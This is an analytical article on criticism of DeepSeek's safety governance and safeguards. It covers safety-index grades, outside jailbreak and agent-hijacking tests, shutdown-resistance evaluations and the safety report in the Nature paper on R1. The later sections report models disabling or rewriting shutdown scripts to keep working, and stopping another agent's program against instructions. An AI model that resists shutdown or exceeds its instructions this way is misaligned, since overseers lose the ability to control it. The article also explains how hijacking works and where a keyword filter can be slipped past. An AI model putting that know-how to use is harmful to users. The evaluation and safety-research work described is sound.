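# Does DeepSeek Neglect Safety? The Criticism and the Nature Paper on R1

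## What are critics accusing DeepSeek of?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. It makes large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write and answer questions. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, which helps it with mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use the model commercially, alter it or train other models on its output.

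People can use R1 in two ways, and much of the dispute depends on the difference. DeepSeek runs the model on its own servers and offers it through a website, an app and a programming interface. The company can filter the answers this service gives, suspend accounts or replace the model overnight. R1 is also an open-weights model, so anyone can download its weights (the billions of numbers set during training) for free and run it on their own machines. They can retrain their copy to stop refusing requests, and DeepSeek cannot recall it.

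Critics make two separate charges, one about governance and one about safeguards. The governance charge is that DeepSeek releases powerful models without telling the public how it manages severe risks. By late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had each published a safety framework, a policy stating which severe risks the developer tests for, what results would make it act and what it would then do. DeepSeek had not published one. Developers also often publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities, tests and known risks, but critics found little about risk testing in the documents that came with R1. The safeguards charge is that DeepSeek's models give way too easily to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give answers it was trained to refuse.

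A company can lack a safety framework without releasing a model that complies with harmful requests, and vice versa. The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a set of report cards from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has an example of each. xAI had a published framework with numerical thresholds, yet its Grok 4 correctly refused only 40% of the requests in AIR-Bench, a collection of 5,694 prompts that violate regulations or company policies. Alibaba had no framework, yet a model from its Qwen3 family refused 79%, more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (74%) and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (71%), whose makers both had one. R1 refused 48%. The remedies also differ. Publishing a framework would not change the copies of R1 that people have already downloaded, and even if a model had excellent refusals, outsiders still wouldn't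 know what its maker would do if it found that its next model could help build a weapon.

### The AI Safety Index

The index is the most systematic evidence for the governance charge. The institute's staff gather what each company has published, add benchmark results and press reports, and send the company a survey. A panel of outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gives each company letter grades in six domains. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domains. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so a reviewer may give one indicator more weight than all the others.

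The second edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) was the first to include DeepSeek. It gave the company an F, with a score of 0.37, the lowest of seven companies, and failing grades in four of the six domains. The institute told DeepSeek to fix its "extreme jailbreak vulnerability" before the next release, publish risk evaluations with future models, and write a comprehensive safety framework. In December, DeepSeek's overall grade rose to a D, which placed it seventh of eight companies, slightly above Alibaba.

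| Domain | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | D (1.00) |
| Current harms | D | D+ (1.67) |
| Safety frameworks | F | F (0.55) |
| Existential safety | F | F (0.00) |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | D (1.14) |
| Information sharing | F | C- (1.74) |
| Overall | F (0.37) | D (1.02) |

DeepSeek got an F for safety frameworks because it had no public framework to grade. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had none either, but answering the survey helped it get a D-. It described its safety team and reported a written rule that it must notify a regulator if a model crosses its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. DeepSeek, like Meta and Alibaba, did not return the survey.

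The Future of Life Institute's evidence sheet lists almost no evidence of risk assessment for R1. The institute looked for tests of whether the model could help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, do AI research on its own, or scheme against its developers, and entered "Not Mentioned" for all of them. It also found no outside testing before release and no bug bounty, a reward for people who report flaws. None of the eight companies, including DeepSeek, had run a controlled trial of how much its model helps people do harm or commissioned an independent review of its own safety evaluations, so these two gaps are weaker grounds for criticizing DeepSeek in particular.

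The institute did credit DeepSeek's employees with becoming more outspoken about the risks of advanced AI. One researcher, Chen Deli, told a state-backed technology conference that freeing humans from work entirely would shake society to its core. The reviewers also commended the company for helping to write national safety standards. They did not list the *Nature* paper on R1 as progress. It had appeared in September 2025, well before the institute stopped collecting evidence on 8 November, yet the sheet still showed no dangerous-capability tests. DeepSeek's risk assessment grade nevertheless rose from F to D, and the institute did not explain why in its published comments on that domain.

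Some of the improvement probably comes from changes in the index. Between the two editions, the institute went from 33 indicators to 35 and from six reviewers to eight. It dropped two tests of resistance to attack, one by the UK's AI Security Institute and one by the technology company Cisco, because it could not repeat them on newer models. It replaced them with a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety that mixes jailbreak resistance with measures such as overconfidence and deception. The July edition had singled DeepSeek out on resistance to attack. The institute also moved companies' dealings with lawmakers from the governance domain to information sharing, where DeepSeek's standards work now counts in its favour. DeepSeek's governance grade fell slightly, while its information-sharing grade jumped. For the first time, the reviewers also received a summary of Chinese regulation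 alongside the evidence in each domain. These changes make the rise from 0.37 to 1.02 weak evidence that DeepSeek's conduct improved. In July 2026, DeepSeek's grade fell from a D back to a failing grade.

A safety framework counts toward only one of the six domains averaged into the overall grade, so that grade shouldn't be read as a verdict on DeepSeek's missing framework. If DeepSeek had matched Meta's 1.62 for frameworks in December, its overall score would have been about 1.20, which is still a D.

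There is also some reason to discount the information-sharing domain, because a careful developer could still score poorly on two of its ten indicators. These measure whether a company filled in the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

### Stanford's transparency index

The December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reportedly gave DeepSeek 32 points out of 100 and OpenAI 35. The safety panel had graded the two companies far apart that same month, giving OpenAI a C+ (2.31).

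The gap makes sense given what earns a point. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* awards one point or none for each item a developer might disclose. DeepSeek scores for releasing the weights, for its licence, for a change log, for naming the channels that distribute the model, and for stating the numerical precision at which the model runs. Most of these disclosures come naturally with an open release, and they are far more useful to a programmer than to a safety reviewer. OpenAI misses some of the same points because it keeps the weights of its frontier models private, but the safety panel gave it credit for its framework and for documenting a wider range of risk tests than its peers.

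The two scorecards agree where they overlap. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek a point for listing the risks it considers, such as false statements, privacy breaches and discrimination, and another for saying that it used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make R1 less harmful. It gave no points for measuring those risks, showing that the training reduced them, naming any outside evaluator, or stating the level of risk at which the company would hold a model back. The near-tie with OpenAI therefore shows that DeepSeek is fairly open about engineering, but it does not rebut the governance charge.

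Unlike the safety panel, Stanford's scorers demonstrably used the *Nature* paper, since they cite its supplement on R1's training data. They still gave DeepSeek zero for risk evaluation, commenting that it had provided no information. This may be because the indicator covers results that a developer discloses at the time of release, and the paper came out eight months after R1.

### Chinese rules and the case for the defence

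The best-known reply to the grades comes from the Future of Life Institute, which issued them. In July 2025 it conceded that it was scoring companies on self-governance and information-sharing, norms "far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture". It also acknowledged that China already regulated advanced AI, so Chinese companies had less need to regulate themselves. In December it added that Chinese firms may have made few voluntary pledges partly because of what their regulators expect of them.

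DeepSeek did have legal duties in 2025. China's *Interim Measures* on generative AI services, from 2023, require providers to remove unlawful content, retrain their models where necessary, and report the matter to the authorities. They also forbid providers to collect unnecessary personal information. Separate rules on "deep synthesis", meaning media that AI generates or edits, require providers to add labels, keep system logs and promptly report illegal material. A binding national standard from 2025 specifies how to mark AI-generated content visibly and in a file's metadata. No comparable national law bound the American developers. The December reviewers praised the Chinese companies for the labelling and incident-reporting that these rules produce.

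This defence covers less than it seems to. According to the Future of Life Institute's own survey of Chinese law, no binding national rule or standard in 2025 explicitly addressed frontier risks, the severe dangers that safety frameworks deal with, such as loss of human control or help with weapons of mass destruction. Shanghai and Shenzhen had local rules on high-risk AI, but these did not apply to DeepSeek, which is based in Zhejiang. The other standards and guidance were voluntary. DeepSeek helped to draft a national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI, which covers training data, model safety and safety assessment but does not mention frontier risks. Another standard, on AI risk management, lists weapons development and loss of control among the risks to identify, as does the government's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a guidance document that calls for regular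 testing. Chinese companies often follow such texts because doing so helps them through the regulator's assessments, but none of the texts required DeepSeek to tell the public what it had tested.

DeepSeek had also made no international promise to publish a safety framework. It had not signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and which include that pledge. It had taken no public position on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It had filed no report under the G7's Hiroshima process, a voluntary disclosure scheme, but China is not a G7 country and the other Chinese developers had not filed either. The missing framework therefore broke no such pledge. Z.ai had signed at Seoul and still had no public framework at the end of 2025, which is arguably more awkward. But Z.ai's signature and survey answers show that a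 company under Chinese law was free to say more than DeepSeek did.

DeepSeek may also have tested more than it disclosed. The Future of Life Institute admits that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice when working from public documents. Z.ai, for example, described in its survey answers an emergency drill and a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within twelve hours, neither of which an outsider would have guessed from its public documents. DeepSeek may have had less freedom to talk, since Reuters reported in early 2025 that Beijing had told it not to deal with the media without approval. Under Stanford's rules, a developer earns the mark for risk thresholds even if it merely states that it has none, so DeepSeek's zero there means only that it said nothing. These points are a good answer to the claim that DeepSeek did no safety testing before it released R1, but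 they don't answer the complaint that it released weights nobody could recall and left the people who would live with the result unable to check.

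## How well did DeepSeek's safeguards hold up in outside tests?

Outsiders started testing R1's refusals within days of its release. Most gave the model a list of harmful requests, often with a jailbreak, and counted how often it complied. Some later tests also covered how DeepSeek's models behave as agents, meaning programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

### The first tests of R1

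On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported a test result that made headlines. They drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests, and used a program to search automatically for a jailbreak for each one. The program succeeded on all 50. According to Fortune (2025), R1's answers included misinformation, chemical recipes and instructions for cybercrime.

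The researchers also attacked five other models, which SecurityWeek lists as Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks succeeded 26% of the time against o1 and 36% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. But Futurism noted that Meta's Llama 3.1, another open-weights model, failed 96% of the time, or on 48 of the 50 prompts, compared with all 50 for R1. The test is therefore good evidence that R1 was much easier to jailbreak than o1 or Claude, but it provides no evidence that R1 was unusually weak for an open model. Cisco counted a prompt as a failure if its program found any jailbreak that worked, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that R1 answered every harmful question when someone simply asked.

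Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Its experiment could not show this, because it did not compare R1 with a version trained differently, and Llama, which is not a reasoning model, did almost as badly. Cisco also had a commercial interest, since it used the post to recommend that businesses buy third-party guardrails (filters that check a model's inputs and outputs) and to mention its own product, AI Defense.

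The same caution applies to Enkrypt AI, which sells security testing for AI models. Its *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025), also from January, found R1 eleven times as likely as o1 to produce harmful output and four times as likely to write insecure code. It found R1 about as biased as GPT-4o and o1, but three times as biased as Claude 3 Opus. The summary gives the harm and code comparisons only as multiples, which are hard to interpret without the underlying rates. A model could be eleven times as likely to fail because it fails 11% of the time rather than 1%, or 99% rather than 9%.

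A third warning came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a direct competitor, whom Schneider (2025) interviewed for *ChinaTalk* in early February. Amodei said that Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about bioweapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did worse than basically any other the company had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information". He gave no prompt count, model version or score, so nobody can check the claim, and he spent much of the interview arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China. Many retellings leave out that he did not think the models of the day were "literally dangerous in this way", though he thought they might become so later that year or the next.

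### The US government's evaluation

The most thorough test of DeepSeek's safeguards in 2025 came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department. On 30 September it published results from 19 benchmarks comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4).

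NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Ambiguity in the requests doesn't explain this compliance, since their malicious intent was clear. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that DeepSeek models complied with 95% to 100% of requests about topics such as phishing and malware, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models.

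CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent reads while doing its job, and the agent follows them. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is the victim rather than the person misusing the model. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average twelve times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. According to Ticong, R1 tried to send out two-factor security codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

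The Trump administration presented these findings as a reason to buy American AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called DeepSeek's models "adversary AI" and said the report showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The president's AI Action Plan required CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and its report also faulted DeepSeek on price, performance and its repetition of Chinese Communist Party narratives. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that Representative Darin LaHood promptly used the report to seek support for a bill banning DeepSeek from government devices.

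The sharpest criticism of the CAISI report came from Eric Hartford, a developer who makes models without refusals and so has a stake in the matter. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he calls the report a "political hit piece" and complains that CAISI used private benchmarks nobody else can reproduce and left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral. He also says CAISI conflated the risks of using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to servers in China, with those of running the weights at home, which doesn't send data to anyone. Hartford is right that a high jailbreak rate isn't evidence of spying or a hidden back door, and NIST's summary of the findings alleges neither.

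His complaint about the missing open models is only partly right. One of the American models, gpt-oss, has open weights. If CAISI included it in the jailbreak test, openness alone cannot explain the gap, since by Ticong's account no American model went above 12%. But CAISI's choice of models probably made the American side look better. It tested nothing from Meta, whose Llama had failed Cisco's test almost as badly as R1, and nothing from xAI, whose Grok 4 refused fewer of the AIR-Bench requests than R1 did. Nor did it test DeepSeek's V3.2, which had come out that same week, according to Tom's Hardware.

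The comparison has another problem, which Hartford doesn't raise. Ticong writes that CAISI ran the models' weights on its own machines. But the makers of GPT-5 and Opus 4 keep those weights private, so CAISI must have reached these models through a hosted service, where a company can add filters. Some of the gap between 94% and 8% may therefore come from filters rather than the models themselves. Testing DeepSeek's model without filters is right for people who download its weights, but the 94% figure is a weaker guide to what users of DeepSeek's own app would get.

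These flaws might account for some of the gap, but it is so large that they are unlikely to explain all of it. In DeepSeek's own tests, reported in the *Nature* paper, R1 was also far less safe under jailbreaks. Hartford himself accepts that the models are easier to jailbreak. He attributes this to DeepSeek spending less on safety training, which does little to rebut the charge of neglect.

### The tests of 2026

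CAISI tested DeepSeek again in spring 2026, after the release of V4 Pro, but this time it published results only on ability and cost, not safety. CAISI (2026) found V4 Pro to be the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind the American frontier, and cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

CAISI tested V4 Pro's safeguards in July, when it compared the model with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested each model on 30 malicious hacking requests, both without a jailbreak and with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open models it tested, including DeepSeek's. GLM-5.2 also answered fewer sensitive biology questions than those models, though many more than the American ones. This time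 CAISI acknowledged that the test conditions were unequal, since the American models ran with their makers' filters on and the Chinese models ran without filters, as they would on a user's own machine.

FAR.AI, an American research group, reported in *Security Stress Test* that V4 Pro refused every harmful request made directly, but that attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time.

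Two Beijing groups then tested whether DeepSeek's models allow themselves to be shut down. The first, Fangcun AI, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017, which DeepSeek released on 17 October. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, says the model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including scenarios about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. However, when a message warned the model that a shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

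Fangcun used DeepSeek's public programming interface and says it took no money, free computing or special access from the company. But it works with DeepSeek's rivals, and in November it helped Tencent test the Hy4 model.

DeepSeek did pay the second group, the consultancy Concordia AI, to assess the August version of V4 Pro. Concordia published its report on 25 November. The two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, and *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek promised not to review, change or block the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model with its April predecessor and with GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

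Concordia found the August version substantially safer than April's. However, it still rewrote a shutdown script to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's refusals cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk, and guardrails restored between 18 and 47 points. With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open models, but it was still clearly more likely than they were to help persuade people on harmful topics.

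Fangcun and Concordia tested different models in different scenarios, so their similar rates of 39% and 40% don't amount to the same finding. To lower the rate, Fangcun added an instruction, whereas Concordia added guardrails. Fangcun's drop to 2% suggests that clearly telling the model to accept shutdown can prevent most of this behaviour, at least in that scenario, but the operator has to add that instruction to get this protection.

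Neither figure is an estimate of how often a DeepSeek model would resist shutdown in ordinary use. Faisal (2026) explains in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* that Concordia gave the model a task in a workspace containing a script that would switch it off once the task was done. The 40% is a share of these staged cases, which few users would ever create. In one run the model edited the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and kept working. This shows that the model will sometimes block its own shutdown without being asked, but not that it wants to survive, and Concordia warned against reading intent into the behaviour. Fangcun's researchers attributed it to a drive to finish the job. Concordia's summary gives no shutdown rates for the three rival models, so the result cannot show that DeepSeek is worse than its competitors.

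Both groups also noticed that the models often seemed to recognize that they were being tested. Faisal reports signs of this in 80% of Concordia's shutdown runs without guardrails. This could push the rates either way, since a model might behave better when it detects a test, or it might treat the script as a puzzle with nothing real at stake. Concordia AI advises care in interpreting these results.

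### Do refusals matter if anyone can remove them?

A more basic objection to nearly all of the jailbreak results is that anyone with R1's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, so a criminal does not need a clever prompt. On this view, it makes little difference whether an open model resists 8% or 94% of jailbreaks. The most worrying users will run a copy that never refuses, so the danger depends on how much the model could help them.

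CAISI agrees in its July report that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are, and calls its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Amodei told Schneider that, for security, a model's power matters more than whether its weights are open. Refusal tests can also overstate the danger, because a model can comply without giving useful help. CAISI's biology test, for instance, measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct.

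The evidence about what DeepSeek's models can do is more reassuring, though not entirely. Concordia AI judged V4 Pro's dangerous abilities to be below those of both the best proprietary model and the best open one in all five areas it tested: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. V4 Pro could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks and might make certain laboratory problems easier to solve. CAISI estimated its success rate on a set of difficult hacking challenges at 32%, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But if DeepSeek stays about eight months behind the best American models and keeps publishing its weights, it will soon release a model that can do what those models do today, and nobody will be able to recall it.

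The objection is right about determined attackers, but most people are not. In the week after its release, V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and it processed about 33.6 trillion tokens (the small units of text that models read and write). People who use a model this way get the host's version and cannot retrain it. A refusal may well be enough to stop an impulsive teenager or a small-time fraudster. A business that builds a product on the model can add its own guardrails, as Hartford recommends, but Concordia's results suggest that these will restore only part of the protection that a good jailbreak removes.

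The objection also doesn't apply to the hijacking and shutdown results. Someone whose agent leaks their passwords would have wanted more protection and had no wish to remove it. An open model that resists hijacking still resists it after an honest user downloads it.

Refusal tests also reflect on the developer. Cisco's assessment cost less than $50, so DeepSeek could easily have run a similar one before releasing R1. Either it did not check, or it checked and released the weights anyway. By late 2026 it was paying an outside group to test its models. That is a real change, but the timing still matters because DeepSeek cannot recall weights once they are released. The August version of V4 Pro was available for anyone to download for more than three months before Concordia's report came out. Stan notes that Tencent, by contrast, had outside firms test Hy4 before releasing it.

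## What did the Nature paper disclose about R1's safety, and what did it leave out?

DeepSeek published its own safety tests eight months after it released R1. On 17 September 2025, *Nature* published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which explains how the company trained the model. The main text has only a short statement on safety, and the test results are in a twelve-page report in the supplementary information.

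### How the safety report came about

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also posted a preprint, a paper that has not been peer reviewed. Stanford CRFM found no risk evaluation in it. According to an editorial in *Nature*, the journal's reviewers complained that the manuscript had too little on safety testing and no estimate of how easily someone could turn R1 into an unsafe model. DeepSeek added the safety report in response. *Nature* published a peer review file with the paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* lists safety among the details that DeepSeek clarified for the reviewers.

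The reviewers therefore deserve some of the credit for the report. But DeepSeek chose to submit R1 to peer review, and it was apparently the first major language model to go through that process. DeepSeek added the same safety report to the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in January 2026, so someone who opens it today could easily think, wrongly, that these results came out with the model.

In the main text, Guo and colleagues concede two dangers. A jailbreak can make R1 produce dangerous content such as plans for making explosives, and R1's stronger reasoning makes such plans more workable. Anyone can also weaken a public model's protections by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. They still rate R1's safety as "moderate" on its own, comparable with that of the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and "superior" with DeepSeek's risk control system added.

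The paper also describes R1's safety training. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe, and used them to train a separate model that scores answers for safety. DeepSeek then rewarded R1 based on those scores, which covered its reasoning as well as its final answer. It used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because more of it could lead R1 to exploit flaws in the scoring model. The paper compares three unfinished versions of R1 with the final one on mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but not on safety, so readers can't tell how much the safety training helped.

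### How the risk control system works

The risk control system is a filter around DeepSeek's hosted service. After each exchange, it compares the user's message with a fixed list of keywords. It flags any conversation with a match and sends it to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that does not write out long reasoning. V3 is instructed to check R1's answer against 11 safety standards and list any that the answer violates. The system then uses this review to decide whether to withdraw the answer.

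V3 reviews a conversation only if the user's message matches a keyword. The keyword check doesn't cover R1's reply, so a harmful request in innocent-sounding words would escape review however alarming the answer was. The review also happens after R1 has answered, so a user may be able to copy the text before it disappears.

DeepSeek published V3's full instructions, including the standards, but not the keyword list. One standard bans advice on illegal activities, including making weapons and controlled biochemicals. Others ban profanity, predictions of a stock market crash within six months, and lessons in bypassing network restrictions. Most of the standards seem designed to keep a public chatbot lawful and polite, and only a small part concerns catastrophic misuse.

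The filter does not come with the downloaded weights. By the time the paper appeared, people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, 10.9 million times. DeepSeek recommends that developers who offer R1 as a service add a similar filter, and it has published instructions they can start from. But to copy the design exactly, a developer would have to run V3, which has 671 billion parameters, alongside R1.

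### What DeepSeek's tests found

DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the risk control system. It tested competitors' models with whatever filters their makers had in place. The table includes GPT-4o because DeepSeek chose it as the standard of comparison for R1.

| Test | Measure | R1 without risk control | R1 with risk control | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six public benchmarks | Average safety score (higher is safer) | 85.9 | 95.0 | 92.2 |
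| HarmBench, one of the six | Safety score (higher is safer) | 35.0 | 89.3 | 72.7 |
| 1,120 in-house questions | Unsafe rate (lower is safer) | 25.2% | 8.5% | 22.0% |
| Questions in 50 languages | Safety score (higher is safer) | 74.2% | 85.9% | 75.2% |
| In-house questions with jailbreaks | Unsafe rate (lower is safer) | 85.9% | 4.3% | 30.4% |

The figure 85.9 appears three times by coincidence. It is R1's average score on the public benchmarks without the filter and its safety score across 50 languages with the filter, both respectable results. It is also R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks without the filter, which means that R1 gave a harmful answer to about six in every seven jailbreak prompts.

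Without the filter, R1 averaged 85.9% across the six benchmarks, but that average alone is misleading because R1 failed seriously on one of them. It scored 35.0% on HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests that Cisco had also used, and between 94.8% and 97.5% on the other five. Without HarmBench, the average would be 96.1%.

The filter raises this average from 85.9 to 95.0, and that increase also comes entirely from HarmBench. DeepSeek lists a single R1 score for each of the other five benchmarks and uses it in both averages. It took four of those scores from HELM, a public leaderboard at Stanford.

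DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench result to requests involving intellectual property, such as one for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", which R1 did not refuse. But *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes 400 text requests, of which only 100 ask for copyrighted content. If DeepSeek used the full text set, R1 failed 260 requests. At least 160 of those failures must then have come from the other 300 requests, which cover subjects such as cybercrime, harassment, and chemical and biological weapons, so copyright can explain at most 38% of the failures.

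R1's visible reasoning explains some of the rest. When DeepSeek hid the reasoning and judged only the final answer, the unfiltered HarmBench score rose from 35.0 to 58.0. R1 apparently often wrote something harmful while reasoning and then gave an acceptable answer. This is only slightly reassuring, because anyone who runs the weights can read the reasoning. Even at 58.0, R1 failed 42% of requests, and copyright could account for at most 25 percentage points of that.

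For its in-house test, DeepSeek wrote 20 Chinese questions on each of 28 topics and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. A later version of GPT-4o judged the answers, and its verdicts matched human ones in over 95% of a sample. The risk control system cut R1's rate of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5% but raised its refusal rate from 5.6% to 27.3%. DeepSeek considers the added refusals a drawback because it prefers a safe answer that explains the danger to a flat refusal.

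DeepSeek also claims that R1 handles questions about illegal and criminal behaviour "exceptionally well". The claim is true only with the filter on, when R1's unsafe rate in that category was 6.6%. Without the filter, the rate was 28.9%, the highest of any model in the comparison.

The language test used 9,330 questions, most of them translations of the in-house set. A safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none. A program that refused every question would score 80%, higher than either GPT-4o or R1 without its filter. The test is more useful for finding languages in which a model's safeguards fail badly. By DeepSeek's standard R1 had no such languages, since it scored above 60% in all 50 languages tested even without the filter.

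For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek randomly attached templates from a collection of 2,232 jailbreaks to its in-house questions. Without the filter, R1's unsafe rate rose from 25.2% to 85.9%, and it refused only 1.9% of the time. With the filter, the unsafe rate was 4.3%, lower than the 8.5% for plain questions. The templates may have contained words on the keyword list, which would have triggered more reviews. If so, an attacker who avoided those words would get unsafe answers more than 4.3% of the time. The low rate also had a big drawback, since the service refused 87.3% of the prompts.

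### Is R1's safety really "moderate"?

The comparison with GPT-4o is reasonably accurate when people ask harmful questions directly. Without the filter, R1's unsafe rate on the in-house questions was 25.2%, against 22.0% for GPT-4o, and the two scored within a point of each other across the 50 languages. But "moderate" is generous, because DeepSeek's safety report groups the models by their unsafe rates on these questions and puts both GPT-4o and unfiltered R1 in the lowest tier, "relatively unsafe".

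Under jailbreaks, R1's unsafe rate was 85.9%, compared with 30.4% for GPT-4o. Some of that gap may come from OpenAI's filters, which were on during the test. However, DeepSeek tested both R1 and V3 without a filter, and V3's unsafe rate was only 36.4%. V3 and R1 started from the same base model, so the difference between them probably comes from their later training or from the reasoning that R1 writes out. An outside study, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), also found R1 substantially less safe than V3.

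Cisco's test lacked a comparison like this, so it could not show whether DeepSeek's training methods had weakened R1's safeguards. The V3 result makes that more plausible, but it does not show that the low cost of the training was the cause.

DeepSeek explains this differently, saying that open models are more exposed to jailbreaks because people run them without a filter. Its results for Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 don't fit this well. Under jailbreaks, that model gave unsafe responses 29.7% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o. Unless Qwen2.5 had a filter that DeepSeek doesn't mention, an open model from the year before R1 resisted the same attacks far better than R1 did.

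### What the paper leaves out

The paper's largest omission is that it reports no tests for frontier risks. HarmBench includes requests about chemical and biological weapons, but DeepSeek gave no separate score for them. Although the researchers warned that R1's reasoning makes dangerous plans more workable, they reported no measurement of this effect.

DeepSeek also reported no fine-tuning test, although the reviewers had raised the risk that fine-tuning could weaken R1's safeguards and DeepSeek acknowledged it in the ethics statement. Such a test would train R1 on a small set of harmful examples and measure how often it still refused harmful requests. FAR.AI had published similar tests in *Illusory Safety* in February 2025, seven months before the Nature paper. Its researchers fine-tuned a smaller model derived from R1, along with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found all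 of them vulnerable. The companies behind the other three models offered fine-tuning through their own services, where they could restrict the training data, but DeepSeek has no such control over other people's copies of R1.

DeepSeek also did not say what result would have made it withhold R1. The closest thing to a threshold in the safety report is the 60% line below which DeepSeek calls a language "high-risk" for a model, but it does not attach any action to that line.

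The paper also contains no evidence that DeepSeek ran these tests before releasing R1. The company recorded the HELM scores in April 2025, three months after the release. It compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic launched in February. DeepSeek may have tested R1 on its own questions earlier and added the comparisons later, but it gives no dates to show this.

Outsiders would have trouble repeating DeepSeek's in-house tests. The paper's data statement covers samples of training material but does not mention the safety questions or the jailbreak templates. Hartford's complaint that CAISI relied on private benchmarks therefore applies to DeepSeek too. But DeepSeek had an incentive to make R1 look good, so the 85.9% unsafe rate under jailbreaks is hard to dismiss as the product of bias against R1.

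### Praise, complaints and the two charges

The paper was well received. *Nature*'s editorial urged other AI companies to submit their models to peer review. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that it was "a very welcome precedent". He said it is very hard to judge whether AI systems pose risks unless companies share this sort of information. Another reviewer, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". He was referring to the training method, which others can now check and improve, and not to safety.

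Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) presented the paper as a significant shift toward transparency by a Chinese company. That is partly fair, because few developers would volunteer that their model gave harmful answers to most jailbreak prompts, and DeepSeek published that figure beside much better results for its competitors' models.

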